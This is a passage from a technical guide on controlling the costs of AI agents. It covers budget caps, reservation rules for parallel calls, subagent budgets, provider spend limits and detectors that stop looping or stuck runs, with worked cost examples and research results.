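A single agent usually spends money more slowly, because it waits for each model response before it continues. At the average of 11 cents a call that Zhu and colleagues measured, an agent making a call every ten seconds costs about $40 an hour. If an alert arrived eight hours late, one agent would spend about $320 during the delay, and 100 such agents would spend almost $32,000. Late alerts therefore matter most for fleets of agents and for tools that can start many jobs at once.

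Lambda's limit of 16 wouldn't suit most agents. A function normally runs the same code on each pass and rarely has a good reason to trigger itself many times. A coding agent may need 16 calls just to read the relevant files and run the tests, so the number of passes is much weaker evidence of whether it is stuck.

Agents have an advantage over the older systems because the harness can calculate the cost of each model call without waiting for the provider's bill. But if the agent rents a machine, the charge may not appear until the next day, so the harness has to limit the number of machines or how long they run.

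## Limits on steps, time, tokens and money

A harness can end a run that reaches a cap on steps, time, tokens or money. Each cap covers only part of what a run consumes, so a run can stay within one cap and still cost far more than its owner expected.

### What each cap counts

A step cap ends any loop in which the agent keeps starting new steps, and it can be set without price data. But it counts cheap and expensive steps the same. With the context growth from earlier examples (10,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per step), the input for 50 steps on Opus 5.5 costs $11.80 at full price. If the agent reads large files and adds 20,000 tokens per step, the input for 50 steps costs $100. A single step can also rent a machine or start a subagent, and the cap doesn't count what either spends afterward.

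A timeout can end a call that hangs, but time is a poor measure of cost. At the earlier estimate of about $40 an hour per agent, 100 agents with a one-hour timeout could still spend $4,000. The timeout may also end a cheap run that was only waiting for a slow build.

An output cap limits how much the model can write in one call, but not the number of calls. A token cap on the whole run covers every call but doesn't account for differences in price. On Opus 5.5, ten million tokens cost $2 if the provider reads them from the cache and $200 if the model writes them.

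A money cap measures all of this in one unit, but the harness needs a current price for every model and every kind of token. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) describes caps in a gateway, a service that forwards requests to models from different providers. The caps work only for models with known prices. Similarly, Anthropic's service for hosting agents won't create a session with a budget unless every model the session can run has a public list price (Avilla, *Budgets*, 2026).

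Tools may add charges that a spending cap doesn't cover. Anthropic's session budget covers only model tokens. Suppose each step costs 2 cents in tokens and 25 cents for a lookup in a commercial database. A $5 cap on token costs would allow 250 steps, which would add $62.50 in lookups. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* quotes a consultant's example in which a user asks Copilot for last night's sales, and Copilot gets them from Salesforce and then opens a ticket in ServiceNow. All three companies bill separately by use.

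Rate limits slow spending without limiting the total. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes limits on each user's consumption across every tool, model and agent behind a gateway. A user whose limit works out to $1 a minute can still spend $1,440 a day. In separate guidance, AWS recommends layered budgets, such as per cycle, per task and per day, enforced outside the agent's control loop.

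### Checking the budget before each call

The simplest money cap adds up the cost after each response and stops the run once the total reaches the budget, so the total may exceed the budget by part of the last call's cost. In Avilla's demonstration, a session capped at 10 cents stopped at 12 cents because the service checks between model requests and lets the last one finish.

Parallel agents can exceed the budget by much more. Suppose 100 agents share a budget of $10, each call costs 50 cents, and the recorded total is $9.90. Because the total is still below $10, the harness lets every agent start a call. When all the calls have finished, the total is $59.90, almost six times the budget.

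To prevent this, the harness should make a call only if:

money spent + money reserved for calls under way + worst-case cost of this call ≤ budget

The reservation works like the hold a hotel places on a guest's credit card:

1. Before each call, the harness calculates the most it could cost.
2. It checks the rule and reserves that amount in a single operation, so that two agents can't claim the same money.
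3. When the response arrives, it releases the reservation and records the actual cost.
4. If the call times out, it keeps the reservation until it knows the cost, because the provider may still charge for the work.

No call can cost more than its reservation, so the total can't exceed the budget. In the example with 100 agents, the harness would reject all the calls and the total would stay at $9.90.

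The harness can calculate the maximum cost of a model call in advance because the input is already fixed and the harness sets the output cap. With 100,000 tokens of context on Opus 5.5 and an output cap of 16,000 tokens, a call would cost at most 82 cents: 50 cents to store all the input in the five-minute cache and up to 32 cents for the output. For a paid tool, the harness also has to reserve the tool's maximum charge. If the tool has no maximum, the harness can't guarantee that spending will stay within budget.

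This caution can delay useful work. If most of the input is already in the cache and the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the same call costs about 5 cents. Yet a new $10 budget would allow only 12 such calls at once, because each reserves 82 cents. A lower output cap would allow more. If the rule blocks a call while others are running, the harness can wait for them to finish and release most of their reservations. It has to stop the run only if no calls are running and the next one still doesn't fit. It should also keep enough money for a final call in which the agent reports what it has done, or the owner may pay for the run without getting an answer.

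### Sharing a budget among subagents

If every subagent gets its own copy of the cap, total spending can grow with the number of agents. For example, if each agent starts five others for three generations, there will be 156 agents including the first, and with a cap of $10 each they could spend $1,560.

The harness can instead charge all subagents to one shared account and apply the reservation rule to that account. Anthropic's session budget also uses a single total that includes every subagent. But with a shared account, one stuck subagent can use up the money the others need.

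Dividing the budget avoids this. Suppose an agent with $10 keeps a quarter and splits the rest equally among five subagents, which each do the same. Each agent in the first generation gets $1.50, each in the second gets 22.5 cents and each in the third gets 3.4 cents. The whole tree can't spend more than $10, and agents in the third generation can't afford the typical 5-cent call, so the budget also limits the depth of the tree.

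When each subagent gets a fixed share of the budget, one with a hard task can run short while another has money left over. The harness can reduce this problem by returning unspent money to the parent agent. It can also combine a shared account with individual limits, for example $10 in total and at most $3 for any subagent and its descendants.

### Controls from providers

Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, counts five spending controls that OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google released between June 18 and August 26, 2026. Baker writes for Torii, which has an interest in selling its own cost tracking, but he usefully distinguishes controls that apply to a single run from those that apply to a whole month.

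If an account has only a monthly cap of $10,000, a runaway agent can spend all of it on the first day, and every other program on the account stops for the rest of the month. A cap of $20 per run would stop the agent much earlier, but wouldn't prevent a faulty program from starting a thousand runs. An organisation that runs agents unattended therefore needs both caps.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a monthly alert and a monthly hard limit for its API. Gateways offer similar limits across several providers. Philemon, McKenney and Zheng (2026) describe the hosting company Vercel's gateway in *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets*. For companies that use Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* suggests alerts at several levels and an added control to enforce a hard limit.

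| Control | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API alert | Organisation or project, monthly | Customer gets a notification |
| OpenAI API hard limit | Organisation or project, monthly | Requests fail after a short delay |
| OpenAI limit for ChatGPT workspaces | One user, monthly | Further use stops, but a task may finish slightly over |
| Google cap for the Gemini API | Billing account or project, monthly | New requests fail after a delay |
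| Anthropic session budget | One session, including subagents | Session pauses |
| AWS budget for Bedrock | One team | Alerts only, unless the customer adds an action |
| Cloudflare gateway limit | User, model or provider, over a chosen period | Requests fail |
| Vercel gateway budget | Team, project or key | Requests fail until the budget resets or the customer raises it |

Some tools also cap individual runs in ways that don't depend on prices. AWS lets customers limit the steps, time and tokens of each run in AgentCore, its service for hosting agents. Anthropic's Agent SDK can cap turns as well as dollars, as described earlier.

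When a project reaches its hard spending limit, OpenAI's API returns error 429, the same code it uses for ordinary rate limits. A retry library that checks only the status code may keep resending a request that can't succeed until the customer raises the limit or the month ends. The harness should read the more specific message, such as "project_spend_limit_exceeded", and end the run.

Customers also can't assume that a limit will keep working the same way. When OpenAI introduced monthly project limits in 2024, it promised that requests over the limit "will be rejected" (Willison, 2024). The forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* later quoted wording describing the same kind of budget as a soft threshold that didn't stop requests. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user reported that a project had spent $1,800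 despite a $1,000 cap. One reply claimed that hard limits hadn't worked for about a year, and another that they had worked until five days earlier.

OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the current hard limits to July 22, 2026. A cautious customer could set a very low limit on a test project and check that requests fail. It also makes sense to check Google Cloud's caps after any billing change, because Google Cloud deletes a project's caps when it moves to another billing account.

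Prepaid credit limits the loss only if it doesn't refill automatically, as in the case of Maxio's chief executive. Google lets Gemini customers prepay up to $5,000. Automatic refill is optional, and automatic charges have a separate monthly limit.

### Rules inside companies

Companies also limit which models employees can use. The economist Ara Kharazian told IT Brew that Ramp, an expense-management company, bans frontier models for certain tasks that run "overnight on a loop over and over again", such as a daily news briefing. The rule makes each run cheaper but doesn't limit the number of runs, so a broken schedule could still waste money, though more slowly.

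Domino Data Lab, a software company, divided its annual AI budget into monthly token allowances for each team and employee, based on the value it expected each person to add. Previously it had no limits, and some employees ran up exorbitant bills. Employees can now approve their own requests for more tokens, so the allowance prompts them to reconsider but isn't a hard limit. It won't stop an overnight run if the employee has already approved a large increase. The cost of a token allowance also varies widely by model.

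### Choosing the size of a cap

The best guide to setting a cap is how much earlier successful runs of the same kind used. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends measuring a representative sample of runs and starting at the 99th percentile, which only one run in a hundred exceeds. In one experiment with web-search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly allowed 50 tool calls per run because only 0.8% of the questions needed more.

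Suppose a team has records of 1,000 runs, of which 900 succeeded. Of the successful runs, 90% cost less than $5, 95% less than $10, 99% less than $20, 99.8% less than $40 and all of them less than $60. A plot of these percentages against cost rises steeply at first and then flattens.

Of the 100 failed runs, 75 ended by themselves for less than $5 each. The other 25 got stuck and cost at least $60 each, and $200 on average, before somebody stopped them. If a cap ends a run that would have succeeded, an employee has to do the work, which costs $100.

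| Cap | Successful runs lost | Spent on stuck runs | Cost of redoing lost work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 90 | $125 | $9,000 | $9,125 |
| $10 | 45 | $250 | $4,500 | $4,750 |
| $20 | 9 | $500 | $900 | $1,400 |
| $40 | 2 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |
| $60 | 0 | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| None | 0 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The $40 cap is cheapest here, though the table leaves out the small saving from cutting short runs that would have succeeded. Raising the cap from $20 to $40 lets seven more runs succeed but adds $500 of waste, so it is worthwhile only if each lost success costs more than about $71. If redoing each lost run's work cost $20, the $20 cap would be the best in the table.

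If past runs were capped at $20, the team can't tell from the records which ones would have succeeded at $30, so it needs to let a sample run further. With only 50 successful runs, the 99th percentile of cost depends on the single most expensive one. The team should also measure again after changing models.

Separate caps for different kinds of task also help. A single cap of $178, the 99th percentile of session cost in the coding logs of Zhu and colleagues, would let an agent stuck on a trivial task spend almost 300 times the median.

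### When useful runs take many hours

The main objection to low caps is that agents can now do useful work for many hours. A cap based on last year's short tasks could stop a nearly finished migration of a large codebase, wasting everything spent so far. The most expensive runs may also be the most valuable, which would make the fixed cost of $100 per lost success far too low.

This objection is much weaker if the run pauses at the cap and keeps its work. Avilla's agent was writing a market report when it reached the 10-cent cap. It had made 11 tool calls but hadn't written any of the report. After the cap rose to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished at a total of $1.83. A cap that ended the session permanently would have wasted the first 12 cents and left the user without a report.

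Pausing also lowers the best cap in the worked example, because a false alarm now costs $5 instead of $100. Suppose someone reviews each run that reaches the cap, at a cost of $5 in working time, and always recognises whether the run is stuck. With a $10 cap, reviewing 45 useful runs and 25 stuck ones costs $350 and the stuck runs themselves cost $250, for a total of $600. The total is $670 with a $20 cap and $700 with a $5 cap. A less reliable reviewer would reduce the benefit.

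For longer runs, the harness can release the budget in stages and save a checkpoint (a copy of the work and the agent's state) at each one. A coding agent might get $20 to reproduce a bug, another $50 once it has a test that shows the bug, and more only if a person approves. In the attack experiments described earlier, releasing money after evidence of progress allowed far more legitimate tasks to finish than a fixed cap did.

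Human approval also has drawbacks. A run that pauses at 2 a.m. may wait until morning, and people who receive dozens of requests a day may start approving them without looking. Avilla suggests notifying a supervisor program that can raise the cap automatically. That program needs its own maximum, because the run has no hard limit if the program always raises the cap.

Most companies probably have few overnight agent runs. Stevens (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that business token use stays stable during the working week and falls sharply at weekends, like other company card spending. Use would be spread more evenly if most of it came from agents working around the clock. These totals can't show how long individual runs last, since an eight-hour run during office hours fits the same pattern. But they suggest that a company could start with low default caps and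 make exceptions for the few jobs that need to run for days.

### Agents that can see their budget

A harness can also show the agent how much of its budget remains. Liu and colleagues tested this with the Budget Tracker, which follows each tool result with a short note listing the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. It also includes initial guidance on using tools when the budget is large or small. A hard limit still ended the run when either allowance ran out.

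The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions that require searching the web.

| Version | Limit for each tool | Correct answers | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2¢ |
| Ordinary agent | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 8.0¢ |
| Ordinary agent | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9¢ |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8¢ |

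The agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 did about as well as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and cost 31.3% less. When both had a limit of 100, the tracker improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. Some of these gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the agent with the tracker did better in all nine comparisons.

The tracker doesn't necessarily reduce spending. At the same limit of 10, it raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents because the agent used more of its allowance. The problem in these experiments was mostly that agents gave up too early. The ordinary agent, when allowed 100 searches, used only about 14 on average. An agent already inclined to continue might treat a large remaining budget as a reason to keep going.

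Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system, BATS, which takes its remaining budget into account when planning searches and deciding whether to pursue or drop a lead. It answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent. Much of the gain came from using leftover budget for further attempts, as BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped after its first verified answer.

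Later projects give agents more detailed budgets. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) shows an agent how many tool calls and output tokens it has left, and tells it at each turn whether it may search or must answer. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the agent a total budget and a separate price for each tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a model $10,000 for 500 questions and varies the price of a web search from nothing to $10,000. At $20 a search, the model can afford one search per question. In one version, the model has to work out for itself how many searches it can still afford.

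Whether a budget stops a runaway loop depends on what counts against it. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) deducts a tool call from the budget only if the call succeeds. An agent that keeps calling a broken tool would therefore never use up its tool budget, and only the separate limit on output tokens would end the loop.

Anthropic's API, but not Claude Code, can show the model a countdown of the tokens left for the whole task, which helps it finish with a summary before the budget runs out. Anthropic calls the budget a soft hint because the model can exceed it. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task or stop early.

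The countdown counts each token once, even though the harness resends the history with every call. At 2,000 new tokens per step, a budget of 100,000 lasts about 50 steps, during which the provider processes almost 3 million input tokens. After compaction, the harness has to pass in the remaining budget itself, or the countdown restarts from the full amount.

A model can also use information about its budget to decide when to give up. Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs, then replayed them and asked the model at each step whether it could still finish. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, ending each run at the first prediction of failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

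| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | Wrong predictions of failure during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |

The savings figures leave out the tokens used to ask for a prediction at every step. Savings were close to zero on short search tasks, which usually ended before the model predicted failure. Between 42% and 63% of the failed runs never triggered a stop, so an agent that can predict failure would still need a hard limit.

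Training can improve these predictions. It raised a small Qwen model's accuracy in judging whether it could still solve a box-pushing puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. But when Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different kind of task, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score on the original task. A developer would probably have to retrain the model for each new kind of task.

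## Detecting a run that is making no progress

A cap has to be high enough for the longest useful run, so an agent that gets stuck early can still waste most of it. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the 25 stuck runs cost $1,000 under the cheapest cap of $40. A detector that ended each of them at $5 would have reduced that to $125. The harness still needs the cap, because every detector misses some stuck runs. Detectors also raise false alarms, which can end a run that would have succeeded.

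### Counting repeated calls

The simplest detector compares each tool call and its result with earlier ones and fires after a set number of repeats. A threshold of one repeat is too low. In the compacted runs that Chen and colleagues measured, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 52.4% of the runs in which it looped, so ending each run at its first looping action would have stopped more successes than failures.

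Real detectors usually wait longer. The table compares the rules in OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* (part of an open platform for coding agents), Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent), *loop_detection.go* (from a modified copy of the coding agent Crush), OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, and the toolkit of OpenRouter (a service that forwards requests to many models).

| Detector | What sets it off |
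|---|---|
| OpenHands | The same call and result 4 times, the same call with an error 3 times, 3 messages in a row without progress, or 6 cycles of two alternating calls |
| Gemini CLI | 5 identical calls in a row |
| *loop_detection.go* | One call more than 5 times in the last 10 steps |
| OpenClaw | 10 repeats for a warning, 20 for a block |
| OpenRouter | 2 repeats for a note in the record, 3 for a refusal, 6 to stop the run |

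The Gemini CLI figure comes from a comment in *loop guard.rs*, a file in another agent that copied the threshold. That agent also has a hard cap of 200 steps, or 20 for a subagent. Gemini CLI enables loop detection by default but doesn't limit the number of turns unless the user sets a maximum, so a loop that its detector misses could continue for a long time.

OpenHands compares the tool, the content of the call and the model's stated thought, so it might not detect an agent that repeats a command but explains it differently each time.

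OpenClaw's detector is off by default because, according to its documentation, leading models rarely need it. That is consistent with the finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in about a fifth of its runs, since a run with one or two repeats never reaches the detector's threshold of ten. A stricter check is on by default and applies after the context overflows and OpenClaw compacts it. The check ends the run if the next three calls are identical and return the same result. Being strict at that point is sensible because compaction removes the records that help prevent repeats.

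### One loop, three detectors

Suppose the agent from the auth.ts example needs a database that isn't running:

1. It runs the tests and gets three failures.
2. It reads auth.ts.
3. It edits auth.ts.
4. It runs the tests again and gets the same three failures.
5. It reads the database settings.
6. It runs the tests again, reads the same settings again, and continues to alternate between the two.

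As before, the run uses Opus 5.5, starts with a context of 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 tokens per step, and stops at a hard limit of 200 steps. The first detector in the table is hypothetical and fires when neither the files nor the test results have changed for eight steps.

| Detector | When it fires | Input cost by then | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps without a change | After step 11 | $0.88 | $0.19 |
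| OpenHands | After step 15, at the end of the sixth cycle | $1.44 | $0.25 |
| *loop_detection.go* | Never, so the run reaches 200 steps | $167 | $10 |

The rule in *loop_detection.go* misses a loop of two alternating calls because it requires more than five copies of a call in ten steps, and each call appears exactly five times. A rule that requires five identical calls in a row would miss this loop too. According to the comment in *loop guard.rs*, a normal cycle of reading, editing and testing never triggers such a rule. That prevents false alarms, but the rule would also miss a stuck agent that repeats the same cycle.

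If the agent had repeated only the test run from step 4 onwards, OpenHands' detector would have fired after step 7. The other detector would have fired after step 10, the earliest it can fire.

Checking whether the task's state has changed doesn't depend on the form of the loop. zeptoclaw, a small personal assistant that can operate a screen, checks for three unchanged screens in a row. But in the auth.ts example, an agent that made a pointless edit on every pass would never trigger the eight-step rule, because the files would keep changing. The harness could count only changes in the test results, but then it might stop an agent partway through a long rewrite, when many useful steps leave the results unchanged.

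### A slow job and a reworded search

Suppose an agent starts a 30-minute build and checks it once a minute, and each check returns the word "running". OpenHands would flag the agent as stuck after the fourth check, although the agent is doing what it should. The eight-step rule would flag it four minutes later. If the result included a percentage that kept rising, OpenHands would not flag the agent, but the eight-step rule still would, because it depends only on files and test results.

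*Doom loop detection*, from the documentation of the PraisonAI agent toolkit, recommends raising the thresholds or turning off the relevant check for agents that need to poll. Another option is to count repeats only within a short period. The tool described in *loop detection* blocks a call after three identical requests in 30 seconds, so it would allow one check a minute, but it would also miss a real loop in which each pass took 20 seconds. A better solution is often a single tool call that waits for the build to finish, with a time limit, so that the agent doesn't need to poll and the owner doesn't pay for 30 model calls.

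Rewording causes the opposite error. Suppose an agent searches for a company report that isn't online. It tries "Acme annual report 2019", then "Acme Ltd yearly results 2019", and so on, and each search returns a different list of irrelevant pages. None of the rules in the first table would fire. After 100 searches, the input would have cost about $44, or $3 with caching, plus any search fees.

lean_ctx's *loop_detection.rs* addresses this by counting searches as a group, including shell commands such as grep and find. A limit on the group works however the agent words its searches. But an agent exploring an unfamiliar codebase also makes many searches, so a low limit would often stop useful work.

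Measuring similarity has the same drawback. In the full-history runs of Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues found at least one near-duplicate call in 75.7% of tasks. A detector that fired on the first near-duplicate would flag three-quarters of tasks, and it would flag solved tasks more often than failed ones. Switching back and forth between two sets of arguments within three calls was a better warning. Tasks with this pattern had about three times the odds of failure, but they made up only 3.3% of the total.

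Similarity may work better when an agent keeps revising a text. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a method that measures how much the meaning changes between drafts and stops the loop after two consecutive changes below 0.06. In one example, the changes were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the method stopped after four drafts instead of six. Small changes show that the text has settled, but not that it is correct. The quality score was 0.62 when the method stopped and 0.66 in a later round that the paper counts as wasted, although a difference that small may not matter.

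### A second model and the rate of spending

A harness can ask a second model to judge the run, because recognising that a series of different searches is hopeless requires some understanding of the task. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) compares such a monitor with other methods. A leading model reads the run so far and estimates the probability of failure. The researchers adjust the estimates to match observed failure rates and then set a threshold for stopping the run.

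The judge also costs money. Without caching, reading the full history after every step would roughly double the input tokens. Reading it after every tenth step would add only about a tenth, but could delay the alarm by up to nine steps.

An unusual rate of spending is easy to check for, because the harness already has the cost of each model call. This check works best when agents start other agents. If one agent starts 50 others, spending per minute might rise fiftyfold. A single stuck agent usually doesn't stand out. In the auth.ts loop, the input for the 15th call costs about 2 cents with caching, well below the average of 11 cents per call in the logs of Zhu and colleagues.

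### How much early stopping saves

In tests by Lin and colleagues, stopping a run when the model predicted it would fail saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. Most predictions of failure came late, and predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of a failed run. The models also differed in how well they detected failure. On software problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.0% and GPT-5.2 Instant 21.2% on a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms.

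Checking a run repeatedly makes it more likely that a false alarm will stop a successful run. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly predicted failure at 2.2% of the steps it checked in successful runs. If those errors were independent, 20 checks would stop 36% of successful runs. The actual loss was much smaller, at most 4.2 percentage points for any of the models, partly because many runs were short and probably also because the errors clustered in the same runs.

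In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a method to control this risk for the whole run. They trained simple classifiers to predict failure from a model's internal state after each of the first six rounds. They chose the six thresholds together to save as many tokens as possible while keeping a target share of the successful runs. They tested three small models on TextCraft, a game about crafting items, and WebShop, a simulated shop. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved.

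| Task and model | 90% of successes kept | 95% kept | 97% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 6.9% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 26.4% |

The largest savings require losing one in ten successful runs, which many owners wouldn't want. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, repeating the lost 10% of the 900 successful runs would cost $9,000, while all the stuck runs together cost only $5,000 without a cap. The method suits cheap attempts that a program can easily repeat.

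Showing that a detector is safer than this takes a lot of data. A detector that keeps exactly 99% of successful runs has about a 5% chance of keeping 299 out of 299. To be 95% confident that a detector keeps at least 99%, a team therefore needs at least 299 successful test runs, and the detector must not stop any of them. With 149 successful runs and none stopped, the team can claim only 98%.

Ruan and colleagues found that signs visible from outside the model, such as the amount of text and the number of error messages, were barely better than chance in the first round. They became useful in the third or fourth round, when more than a third of runs had already finished. These measures were simple, so a capable model reading the whole trace might do better. The internal-state method requires access that customers of closed models don't have, and the researchers tested it on recorded runs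 of at most 20 rounds. Nobody knows yet how well it would work on a leading agent over hundreds of steps.

Lack of progress is easier to detect when a system can measure its own improvement. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly revise themselves, and stops them when the gains become too small. This saved 48.4% to 91.6% of tokens on three benchmarks, with no clear loss on new test problems. On one benchmark, stopping in the eighth round used 106.72 million tokens instead of 206.90 million and avoided a later version that performed worse. Ordinary agents rarely have a score that measures improvement at each step.

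### What to do when a detector fires

A harness can block the call, warn the agent, restore an earlier state, hand the task to a stronger model or a person, or end the run. Using Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues tested blocking the call, giving two kinds of warning, and ending the run. The last column shows the tokens per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

| Response | Tokens per task | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
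|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,900 | 25.1% | 95,000 |
| Refuse the repeated call | 24,900 | 25.3% | 98,000 |
| Remind the agent that it is stuck | 23,200 | 23.7% | 98,000 |
| Have the agent criticise its own work | 24,100 | 24.3% | 99,000 |
| End the run | 21,600 | 21.7% | 100,000 |

None of the responses reduced the number of tokens used per solved task. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the results give no reason to expect a refusal or a reminder to help much with this model. Ending the run saved about 10% of the tokens and lost about 14% of the solved tasks. It couldn't have saved much more, because the harness ended every run after 30 rounds. Ending a run that could otherwise continue for a thousand steps would save far more.

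An agent may also keep proposing a call after it is refused. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, about repeated tool calls, one reply warns that endless "duplicate call" errors can become part of the loop. It recommends stopping the run and requiring a person to decide whether to resume it. OpenRouter's recommended settings stop the run at the sixth repeat, which also limits the number of refusals.

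Reminders probably work best when the agent only has to finish, as in the *RADAgent* sessions described earlier.

Restoring an earlier state after a loop seems to be untested in published work. It could remove bad edits if the harness has saved a checkpoint, which Gemini CLI can do but doesn't by default. It can't take back an email or a payment. Restoring would also remove the failed attempts from the history, and an agent that has lost the record of a call is much more likely to repeat it. A harness that restores an earlier state should therefore add a short note about what the agent tried and what happened.

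A stronger model may find a way out of the loop that the first one missed. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* describes a setting that runs one turn on a stronger model, then returns to the cheaper one. A cap limits how often this can happen in a conversation, but the documentation gives no success rates. The stronger model also has to read the history without the cheaper model's cache, which costs about 40 cents for Opus 5.5 with 100,000 tokens of context.

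Evidence about handing the task to a person is also lacking, but in some cases a person is clearly the right choice. If the agent in the auth.ts example has no permission to start the database, no model, however capable, can fix the tests. The harness can pause the run and show the person the repeated command and its error message. Once the database is running, the agent can continue from the same point.
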